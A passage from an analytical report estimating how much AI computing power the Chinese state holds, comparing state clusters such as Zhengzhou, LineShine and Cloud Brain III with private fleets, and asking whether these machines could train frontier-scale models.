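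Orders are even weaker evidence of a firm's computing power than spending is. In April 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese firms, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first quarter. The US government then began requiring licences for H20 exports, so Nvidia may never have delivered some of the chips.

Chip sales set only rough limits on the size of Alibaba's, Baidu's and Huawei's own fleets, because Alibaba and Baidu sell some of their chips to others and Huawei sells most of its Ascends. Huawei's customers include Peng Cheng Laboratory and the telecom companies, so crediting Huawei's cloud with all 700,000 H100-equivalents would count their machines twice.

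H100-equivalents also understate these fleets' capacity to serve users, because H20s are much better at running trained models than at training them. ByteDance's and Tencent's products have very large numbers of users, and serving them is probably much of the reason the companies bought the chips.

### The largest single sites

A training run usually has to fit on one site, so a fleet's largest cluster can matter more than its total capacity. The state compares better with private firms on this measure. The Zhengzhou cluster has about one and a half times the capacity of Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, Hebei province. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that site at 32,000 H100-equivalents in July 2026, with 169 megawatts of power for its computers. LineShine and the working part of Cloud Brain III each have about a third of Zhangbei's capacity.

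The data-centre company VNET runs a much larger private site, a campus for large language models in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts its capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, about 60% more than all the state machines in the table combined. Epoch AI says ByteDance may own and use the chips but calls this speculative.

The Ulanqab estimate needs some caution because Epoch AI bases it on satellite images. Epoch infers the power supply from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then calculates how many chips that power could run. It assumes the chips are Huawei Ascend 910Cs, in which case 123,000 H100-equivalents would take about 155,000 of them. ChinaTalk counts only 650,000 of these chips in total, so this campus would have almost a quarter of them. That is possible for a customer as large as ByteDance, but the satellite images would look the same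 if the buildings were half empty.

American sites and fleets are larger still. Elon Musk's xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites at the end of 2025, and the carmaker Tesla reported 120,000 in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares five leading American AI developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, at about 1.74 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used the least, at 615,000, which is still about eight times the Chinese state total of late 2026.

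### The public share of AI supercomputers worldwide

Governments' share of AI computing power has fallen almost everywhere as companies' share has grown. Pilz and colleagues found that governments and universities held about 60% of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and projects with mixed ownership make up the rest.

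During those years, the leading public machines became 1.9 times as fast each year and the leading company machines 2.7 times as fast, a difference that compounds to a factor of about eight over six years. Companies could also justify many more machines because they had millions of users to serve, whereas a government usually builds a few systems for research. The most expensive public systems, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each, while xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion.

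The worldwide trend is fairly reliable even though the dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so better coverage would probably reduce the public share further. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on chip purchases, also shows ownership concentrating in companies. The combined share of the world's AI computing power held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

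The trend's implications for China are much less clear. Chinese machines made up about 15% of the performance in the dataset, so the worldwide figure is compatible with a Chinese public share of anywhere from zero to more than half. Narrowing that range would require sorting the Chinese entries by owner, which outsiders can't easily do because Epoch AI removes names and links from the Chinese clusters in its public dataset and rounds their values to one significant figure.

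Gaps in the Chinese data also bias the public share in opposite directions. State owners have withdrawn from the TOP500, which would make the public share look too small. But the dataset contains only 8,000 of ByteDance's reported 310,000 Hopper chips and none of Tencent's 230,000. Even if all the missing chips were H20s, they would add about 80,000 H100-equivalents to a Chinese total of 110,000. The state machines known from that time are far smaller, so the missing private chips probably outweigh the missing state machines, and the dataset probably overstates the public share in China.

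Estimates of China's share of global AI computing power also differ so much because company chips are missing from some of the data. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites Epoch AI for a Chinese share of roughly 15%, three times the later ownership estimate. The 15% matches the supercomputer dataset, which covers less than 4% of Google's own AI chips. Google is the world's largest owner, so leaving out most of its chips inflates every other owner's share.

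### Adding city clusters and telecom companies

A wider definition of the state, with city clusters and state-owned telecom companies, makes the total noticeably larger.

Shenzhen's city cluster is the best documented. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reports a first phase of 3,000 petaflops in 2025 and a second of 11,000 in March 2026, for a total of 14,000. If these are 16-bit figures, the cluster has the computing power of about 14,200 H100s, more than LineShine.

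The chip count supports the 16-bit reading. DIGITIMES Asia reports roughly 14,000 Ascend 910Cs for the whole cluster. At 781 teraflops each, they would provide 10,900 petaflops in FP16, almost exactly the size of the second phase alone. The count therefore probably covers only the second phase, and the first phase would have other chips. If the whole cluster has only 14,000 chips, it equals about 11,100 H100s.

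The city cluster also seems to be busy. Customers had taken all of the first phase, and nearly 50 companies, universities and research institutes had signed up for the second. DIGITIMES Asia reports 92% utilisation, which presumably means the share of capacity that customers have booked, since large training runs don't come close to 92% of peak speed. The operators also report training Huawei's 718-billion-parameter Pangu model at 93% "linearity", meaning that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. Nobody outside the project has confirmed these results.

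Beijing's public AI computing platform grew from 3,500 petaflops in March 2024 to more than 10,000 a year later, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). The newspaper doesn't give the number format or the chip. 10,000 petaflops equals about 10,100 H100s if the figure is 16-bit and 5,100 if it is 8-bit. Beijing therefore had a public machine about as large as the working part of Cloud Brain III eighteen months earlier.

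The telecom companies are harder to add because China Mobile owns an unknown share of the 100,000 or more cards in companies' large Ascend clusters. If telecom companies owned 50,000 of these cards, the cards would equal about 17,000 H100s (if all were the older Ascend 910B) or 38,000 (if all were 910Cs), by ChinaTalk's conversions. The 50,000 figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out the Nvidia and other chips that the telecom companies own.

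| Group | H100-equivalents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| State laboratories and national centres | 28,500 | 28,500 |
| Zhengzhou cluster | 47,500–49,400 | 76,000–78,000 |
| Shenzhen city cluster | 14,200 | 90,000–92,000 |
| Beijing public platform | 5,100–10,100 | 95,000–102,000 |
| Telecom companies (illustration) | 17,000–38,000 | 112,000–141,000 |

Some projects involve both state and private companies. Blackridge Research's *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* describes a data centre that Alibaba and the state-owned China Telecom have opened with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips. At ChinaTalk's average for T-Head chips, these would equal about 1,500 H100s, too few to affect the comparison whoever owns them.

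Dozens of smaller city centres would raise the wider total further. The centres that Peng Cheng Laboratory linked through China Computing Net had about 2,000 H100-equivalents, excluding Cloud Brain II. The true total could be well above 141,000 if the telecom companies have large fleets.

### Why the official national total doesn't give a share

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put China's AI computing power at more than 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times, and counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards. If the total is in FP16, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. The 75–77 exaflops of the state machines are just under 5% of 1,590, but that may not be the state's actual share.

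LineShine, the Zhengzhou cluster and Cloud Brain III all started up in 2026, after the ministry's count. That alone makes it misleading to compare their capacity with the official total. The state machines already working at the end of 2025 had about 7.2 exaflops, less than 0.5% of that total.

Another difficulty is that the reported total of 1,590 exaflops has no stated number format. The official figure for June 2025 was 788 exaflops, explicitly in FP16, according to Tao. The total would therefore have had to double in six months, while IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. China may have installed chips faster than IDC expected, but a change in the number format or in what the ministry counts could also explain the jump.

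The official total may also cover different kinds of machine. Chinese statistics usually list supercomputing separately from "intelligent computing", so the 1,590 exaflops may not include the new Sunway. The total could also include old cards, chips that mainly run finished models, and sites whose operators overstated what they had installed. Epoch AI's figure of one million leaves out smuggled chips and most of the Chinese chip makers. The official total is about 50% higher than Epoch AI's, and several of these differences could explain the gap.

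### The state's share before and after 2026

At the end of 2025 the state laboratories and national centres had about 7,300 H100-equivalents in known working machines, more than 80% of it in the new Sunway. This was about 0.7% of Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies owned. The older view that state holdings were negligible was therefore about right for these bodies. That view was already doubtful under the wider definition, because Beijing's platform and the first phase of Shenzhen's cluster would have raised the total to as much as 20,000.

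The machines that started up in 2026 increased the narrower total more than tenfold. The share rose less, because companies were buying chips too. If Chinese companies doubled their stock to two million during the year, the state bodies ended it with just under 4% of the combined total. Without the Zhengzhou cluster, they had about 1.4%, still twice the earlier share. The state is an important owner only if that cluster is counted, and the cluster may not belong to the state.

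State bodies also depend more on Chinese-made chips than private companies do. Many are on the US Entity List, so they have little legal access to Nvidia chips. A company such as ByteDance can buy Chinese chips, import the Nvidia models that are permitted and rent others abroad. Chinese chips will probably remain scarce, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of fast memory.

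If current plans hold, private firms' lead will grow again. The planned state systems would add 54,000 to 55,000 H100-equivalents but have no firm dates. Epoch AI projects that the Ulanqab campus alone will add 265,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

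## Whether the machines were built for frontier model training

Even a small holding could matter if the state had built it to train the most powerful models. A frontier training run uses close to the largest total computation known at its date, so a machine powerful enough for one this year may not be next year. People who call a state computer a frontier asset may mean that its planners intended it for such runs, that it is technically able to do them, or that somebody has used it for one. One of these can be true without the others.

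| Machine | Intended for frontier training? | Able to do it? | Used for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | partly, by 2021 | in 2020 and 2021, not since | nearly, in 2021 |
| Cloud Brain III | probably, when planned in 2023 | no | no known run |
| Older supercomputing centres | no | the new Sunway, on paper, in 2022 | speed tests only |
| LineShine | no sign of it | no | no, scientific models only |
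| Zhengzhou cluster | as one purpose among several | barely, for a run of 2025 | no known frontier run |

### What the planners named as the purpose

The clearest statement of purpose is for Cloud Brain II. Gao's 2021 slides list "enough computing power for pre-training" large models among Peng Cheng Laboratory's aims, and name very large AI models and drug research as applications of the machine. But by then the machine had been running for months and GPT-3 was a year old. The 2019 announcement listed general AI uses, so large models seem to have become the main purpose later. Sharing the machine was also an aim, as Gao promised computing power, data and open models to the wider AI community.

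Gao's 2023 claim about Cloud Brain III, which Caixin reported, concerned the machine's size and not a particular model. But frontier training was probably part of the plan. At 35% utilisation, the planned 16,000 petaflops would have completed a training run the size of GPT-4's in 43 days, and the laboratory was already working on its own 200-billion-parameter model.

Shenzhen's planning commission (深圳市发展和改革委员会) lists Cloud Brain as a major science and technology facility for "network intelligence", without mentioning models. The same list includes an upgrade of the city's national supercomputing centre, almost certainly the LineShine project, under the city's science and technology innovation bureau and the Guangming Science City developer. Supercomputing centres normally replace old machines to serve the same kinds of user better, and no published plan for LineShine seems to name large language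 models. Its chip has fast 16-bit arithmetic, but scientists also need that for the AI models inside their simulations.

The 2024 white paper on the National Supercomputing Internet is the best source on the purpose of the centres as a group. In its preface, 超算互联网联合体 mentions large models as a new source of demand for computing power, but the stated goal is for China to go from leading the world in machine speed to leading in what users achieve with the machines, despite foreign restrictions. The network is supposed to share resources, help users solve their problems and earn enough to sustain itself. A frontier training run needs almost the opposite arrangement, in which one developer occupies a whole machine for months.

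Descriptions of the Zhengzhou cluster have varied more. In April 2026 Ma called it the largest facility in China dedicated to AI for science. At the official launch in July, Wu mentioned large-model development alongside scientific AI agents. Zhang (2026), in *China launches domestically developed 100,000-card AI computing cluster*, wrote that the system was for training and running large models as well as for scientific computing. 赵 (2026), in *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！*, added industrial simulation, biomedicine and cybersecurity. In September the Henan news service 大象新闻 (2026) returned to the scientific description, calling the machine a "scientific intelligence" cluster in *依托国家超算互联网核心节点 筑牢数智河南底座*.

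Some of this is marketing, since Sugon wants as many kinds of customer as possible. An August report on state television is more informative because it covered two new clusters together. According to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*, which relays the broadcast, the Zhengzhou cluster specialised in combining scientific and AI computing. The other cluster, a 10,000-card system that China Telecom had opened in the Greater Bay Area, was the one aimed at the next generation of large models. A China Telecom manager said that it would cut the training time of a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months.

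The central government wants large training clusters. According to Ma, its 2026 work report made very large AI clusters a national priority. A year earlier, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) invited companies and public institutions to develop 22 computing technologies and offered government support. One was a platform for training models with trillions of parameters. By 2026, it was supposed to train stably for at least 30 days on 10,000 cards and do useful work at least 95% of the time. The ministry did not assign the task to any of the state machines, so the notice, though good evidence of national policy, is weak evidence of what a particular computer was for.

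### How long a frontier run would take

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. For the whole Zhengzhou cluster, with a 16-bit peak of about 48 exaflops (the middle of the likely range) and 35% utilisation, the training time would be

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{48 \times 10^{18} \times 0.35} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

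A utilisation of 35% is a reasonable middle value. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 100 days on 25,000 Nvidia A100s. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, this implies a utilisation of about 31%. The academy, a research institute under the industry ministry, found that most AI clusters have fairly low utilisation and that 40–50% counts as good.

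DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a much smaller target. It activates 37 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

That is less than 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. On 10,240 of the Zhengzhou cards, with a combined peak of about 5 exaflops, it would take

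$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{5 \times 10^{18} \times 0.35} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 22 \text{ days}$$

The same calculation for the other machines gives these times:

| Machine | 16-bit peak, exaflops | Grok 4 at 20% utilisation | Grok 4 at 35% | Grok 4 at 50% | DeepSeek-V3 at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | 1.05 | 76 years | 43 years | 30 years | 104 days |
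| New Sunway | 5.95 | 13 years | 7.6 years | 5.3 years | 18 days |
| LineShine | 10.9 | 7.3 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 10 days |
| Cloud Brain III, finished | 16 | 5.0 years | 2.8 years | 2.0 years | 7 days |
| Zhengzhou, 10,240 cards | 5 | 16 years | 9 years | 6.3 years | 22 days |
| Zhengzhou, all cards | 48 | 20 months | 11 months | 8 months | 2 days |

The part of Cloud Brain III in trial operation would need 4.5 years to train Grok 4. All the training times for Cloud Brain III and Zhengzhou would double if their advertised speeds turned out to be for 8-bit arithmetic.

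Only the Zhengzhou cluster could finish a run of Grok 4's size in a time a developer might accept, and 11 months would still be unusually long. Pilz and colleagues report that the longest training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and would last 16 months by 2030 if that continued, which implies about three months in 2025. They consider 16 months longer than optimal, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. To finish in 100 days at 35% utilisation, a developer would need about 165 exaflops, or nearly three and a half times the Zhengzhou cluster's computing power.

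Training tests on these machines suggest 35% may be optimistic. In the materials-science test by Zhou and colleagues, LineShine reached 24% of its 32-bit peak. Their second machine, which is probably the Zhengzhou cluster, averaged 26%, including start-up time. At those rates, training Grok 4 would take about six years on LineShine and 15 months in Zhengzhou. A language model uses different arithmetic, so it might do better or worse.

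No public estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say how far the machines now fall short. If the largest runs kept growing by a factor of four to five a year, as Pilz and colleagues found they had in the past, a 2026 run would take 2.0 to 2.5 × 10^27 operations, or roughly four to five years on the whole Zhengzhou cluster. This is an extrapolation, but growth would have to have slowed sharply for the cluster to finish a 2026 frontier run in a practical length of time.

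Judging by peak speed, every machine in the table could complete the DeepSeek-V3 training run in under four months. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the best openly available models when it was released, so the state bodies have enough hardware to train a strong model, though not enough to match the largest runs.

#### Keeping a long run going

These calculations assume that the machine runs without interruption. The industry ministry's target for 2026 gives an idea of what Chinese officials considered ambitious. At 35% utilisation and 95% effective time, 10,240 cards like Zhengzhou's would complete about 4.3 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. That is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 but less than 1% of the computation needed to train Grok 4. An 11-month run on ten times as many cards would be far more demanding, because more parts could fail over a much longer period.

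In July Xataka's *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales en un superclúster* noted that Sugon had not described a job using all 100,000 cards in the Zhengzhou cluster, though more than 70 applications had run on about 10,000 cards. By October more than 20 applications had run on the full system, according to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*.

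One of the largest jobs simulated the exhaust from 33 rocket nozzles. IT之家's *曙光 8000 支撑可重复使用火箭研发，为发动机群尾焰进行“超高清 CT 扫描”* reported that the simulation divided the gas into 6.774 trillion cells. The system kept 99% of its efficiency when the researchers enlarged the simulation along with the number of cards, and 73% when they added cards without enlarging the simulation.

The full-system simulations are good evidence that the network and the cards work at very large scale, but weaker evidence that they can train a language model. In a fluid simulation, each card mostly exchanges data with the few cards that hold neighbouring cells, whereas training a language model requires exchanges among all the cards. The simulations are therefore consistent with Sugon's statement in July, three months earlier, that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards.

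### Who gets the machine time

There seems to be no public breakdown of machine time for any of the large state computers. Published jobs and offers to users are still fairly consistent about how the computers are used, especially at Zhengzhou, where the operator advertises the cluster to almost everyone.

The largest published AI job on the Zhengzhou cluster was scientific. 师 and 郭 report that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology used 45,000 cards there for an atomic-scale simulation that was more accurate than comparable foreign models. The number of cards closely matches the 45,056 accelerators in the test by Zhou and colleagues, so their unnamed machine was very likely the Zhengzhou cluster. The job therefore used most or all of the cluster as it stood that spring.

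Typical AI jobs are much smaller. A research institute in Henan building a database of immune targets for cancer told 师 and 郭 that one of its training runs needs about 500 GPUs and 400,000 card-hours. That is about 33 days on 500 cards, or four hours on the whole cluster if the cards are equally fast. The institute previously rented commercial GPUs from several sources, and its runs often stopped when the owners took the cards back or other users got priority. For such a user, reliable access to a few hundred cards matters more than the size of the cluster.

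The applications Sugon chose to present also suggest a scientific purpose. At a supercomputing conference in October, the company presented ten leading applications of the cluster. WAM's *China unveils top 10 applications of homegrown AI supercluster* (2026) lists a model of the human brain with 100 billion neurons, a simulation of the universe, and a weather model that produces a global forecast at one-kilometre resolution within an hour. Global Times also mentions crop breeding and energy exploration, among other fields. None of the named results is a general language model. However, a supercomputing conference would favour scientific work, and companies may not want to advertise where they train their models.

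The older national centre in Zhengzhou mostly uses AI for regional services. According to 师 and 郭, the centre has developed a geological model to help find minerals and a system that predicts air pollution, and its Songshan supercomputer can analyse about 10,000 video streams at once for city security. Together, these applications would need only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train a frontier model.

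#### What the machine time costs

New users of the National Supercomputing Internet get 200 free card-hours, 10 million tokens of model use and 500 gigabytes of storage, according to 赵. They can earn up to 1,000 more card-hours by inviting friends, and teams that publish examples of their AI work can apply for as many as 1,000 cards. The 200 free hours would run one card for about eight days. If a million new users each used all their free hours on the Zhengzhou cluster, they would occupy the whole cluster for 83 days. Most users probably won't use all their hours, but the platform already has more than 1.4 million registered users.

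The platform values the starter package at about 1,000 yuan. If the package's tokens and storage were worth nothing, a card-hour would be worth about 5 yuan, which is therefore a rough upper limit on the price. At 5 yuan, the computing for a run like DeepSeek-V3's would cost about 27 million yuan ($3.8 million), and for a run like Grok 4's about 4.1 billion yuan ($580 million). A large customer would presumably pay less. Many companies and well-funded laboratories could afford the DeepSeek-sized run, but the machine time alone for the larger run would cost more than twice as much as Sunway TaihuLight did.

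Public subsidies for computing are much smaller. Henan gives smaller companies computing vouchers worth at most 50 million yuan a year in total. At 5 yuan per card-hour, that would buy 10 million card-hours, or about four days of the full cluster. The province clearly designed the scheme to help many small users.

### Idle and fully booked centres

A state-owned machine would be easier to give to a single developer if it were idle. There is some evidence of idle capacity in China, but most of it concerns city-owned AI centres rather than the national centres and laboratories.

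The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that some AI centres are much busier than others, and singled out local ones led by state investors as delivering too little. It said that people tended to focus more on building centres than on running them. It also said that about 90% of training jobs adapt existing models with at most tens of billions of parameters to a particular industry. A centre with about 100 petaflops is enough for these jobs. Training a general model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a cluster with 10,000 high-end cards and at least an exaflops, which most cities don't have.

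Wuxi is an example of weak demand. The city's platform pooled 3,555 petaflops from 20 computing centres, but the academy reported that it had served only 17 companies, for a total of 23.99 million yuan. The centres may have sold much more capacity directly, so these figures don't show how many of their cards were idle.

Other centres report heavy use. One in Ningbo that combines simulation and AI claims that use has exceeded 80% since it opened in January 2023, and that it has handled over 10,000 jobs from about 40 organisations. A small centre in Lichuan, Hubei, passed 80% within three months of offering DeepSeek's models and another Chinese model. Both figures come from centres that the academy presents as successes, and they probably measure how many cards users have booked, not how fast the cards run.

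The government has tried to move work to idle machines. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025) describes a national scheduling platform that connects companies in the east with unused capacity in the west. A Beijing healthcare company used it to complete an AI job in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan, instead of spending more than 2 million yuan on its own servers. The platform makes good use of spare cards, but idle capacity in many small centres doesn't help with a frontier run, which needs tens of thousands of closely connected cards.

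There seem to be no public figures on queues or idle time at Peng Cheng Laboratory or the national supercomputing centres. The laboratory's offer of 80 petaflops to a student competition suggests that Cloud Brain II had some spare capacity in 2021, although the laboratory may have freed it by delaying other work.

### Reasons to count the machines as frontier assets

Cloud Brain II is the best historical evidence that a Chinese state laboratory was willing to use a large part of its main computer to train a near-frontier model and had the engineers to do it. Within a year of opening, the machine had trained PanGu-α, which had more parameters than GPT-3. It later helped train an even larger model with Baidu, and the laboratory could decide to use it this way again.

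The precedent has weakened. PanGu-α probably used a sixth of GPT-3's computation, and the laboratory's best-documented recent model has 2 billion parameters. The laboratory's newer machine is also much further from the frontier. Cloud Brain II could have performed GPT-3's training computation in about ten days, while a finished Cloud Brain III would need 2.8 years to perform Grok 4's.

A more current argument rests on the Zhengzhou cluster, where Sugon says leading AI companies have already pre-trained new models on about 10,000 cards. If this is right, private developers consider the cluster practical for large training runs, and the state could support frontier work without building models itself. Export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to use the cluster.

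No company appears to have said that it pre-trained a model at Zhengzhou. Even a full year on 10,240 cards at 35% utilisation would provide only about 5.5 × 10^25 operations, a ninth of what was used to train Grok 4. Pre-training at this scale is commercially valuable and may produce good models, but the largest runs use far more compute.

The government has a lot of influence over national laboratories and centres, and could presumably also reassign their machines to give one developer priority in an emergency. The 45,000-card job in Zhengzhou shows that the operator there can clear space for one very large user. That cluster has no fixed division between scientific and AI cards, so engineers would not need to rebuild it first.

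That job ran for only 1,000 training steps during trial operation, before the cluster had its full range of customers. Reserving the machine for 11 months would mean turning away hundreds of scientific and industrial projects that Sugon and Henan have used to justify it. The unclear ownership could make this harder, because a private or local owner would probably want compensation. Reassignment is still a plausible option for a national priority, but there is no public sign that the government has planned it.

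In theory, all the state computers in operation, with a combined capacity of about 76 exaflops, would complete Grok 4's training run in about seven months at 35% utilisation. Chinese telecom companies have made progress with training across sites. The academy reports that China Unicom kept more than 95% of single-cluster performance in a test over 300 kilometres, and that China Mobile kept more than 98% with a 70-billion-parameter model. Peng Cheng Laboratory is working on a 1,000-kilometre optical link between Shenzhen and Guizhou, according to HK01.

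The state machines would be much harder to combine than two similar clusters. LineShine, the new Sunway, Cloud Brain III and the Zhengzhou cluster use different chips, each with its own software, and Zhengzhou is more than 1,000 kilometres from Shenzhen. Developers would have to write and tune the same model for each chip and divide the work so that the faster machines were not left idle by the slower ones. Since the Zhengzhou cluster has more than 60% of the combined speed, most developers would probably prefer to use only that cluster.

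A developer can arguably make an important model without a frontier training run. A tenth of the Zhengzhou cluster could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in three weeks. Developers also need computing power for experiments, failed attempts and later training, as well as the people and data to make use of it. With those, a state laboratory could probably train a model that was competitive within China.

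### Reasons to doubt it

Shared access is an obstacle, but a determined government could remove it. Mixed precision counts against LineShine but is a weak objection to the Zhengzhou cluster. The cluster's Hygon cards balance high- and low-precision arithmetic much as Nvidia's H100 does, and developers have trained many leading models on H100s. Its ability to run simulations is therefore little evidence either way about its suitability for training.

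Software is a bigger problem, and harder to judge from outside. 快科技's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* (2026) reports that the system behind the Zhengzhou node is fully compatible with Nvidia's CUDA and that engineers have adapted more than 400 models to it. Adapting a finished model so that it answers questions is much easier than training a new one for months. The system can also reportedly mix cards from several makers, which is convenient for a cloud service, but in a single training run the fastest cards would often wait for the slowest. Still, Zhou and colleagues trained their model efficiently on tens of thousands of cards, so the software can't be as poor as some critics of Chinese chips assume.

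The state has other places to train large models. According to the academy, China Mobile trained its 200-billion-parameter Jiutian model on 15 trillion tokens, using a cluster of more than 10,000 Chinese cards. If every parameter is active for each token, this took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, around nine times as many as the largest documented run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. China Telecom has trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese cards in Shanghai. These companies own their clusters, employ engineers to run them and have products that can use the models. A government that wanted a large general model soon would have good reason to go to them before asking a supercomputing centre to put off other users' jobs.

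Scale is the most serious objection because better software and exclusive access would not remove it. Even at 50% utilisation, which would be excellent, the Zhengzhou cluster would need eight months to match a run from 2025. Sugon's planned second cluster would cut this to about four months if the two could work together without losses. But the largest runs will probably have grown again by the time it opens.
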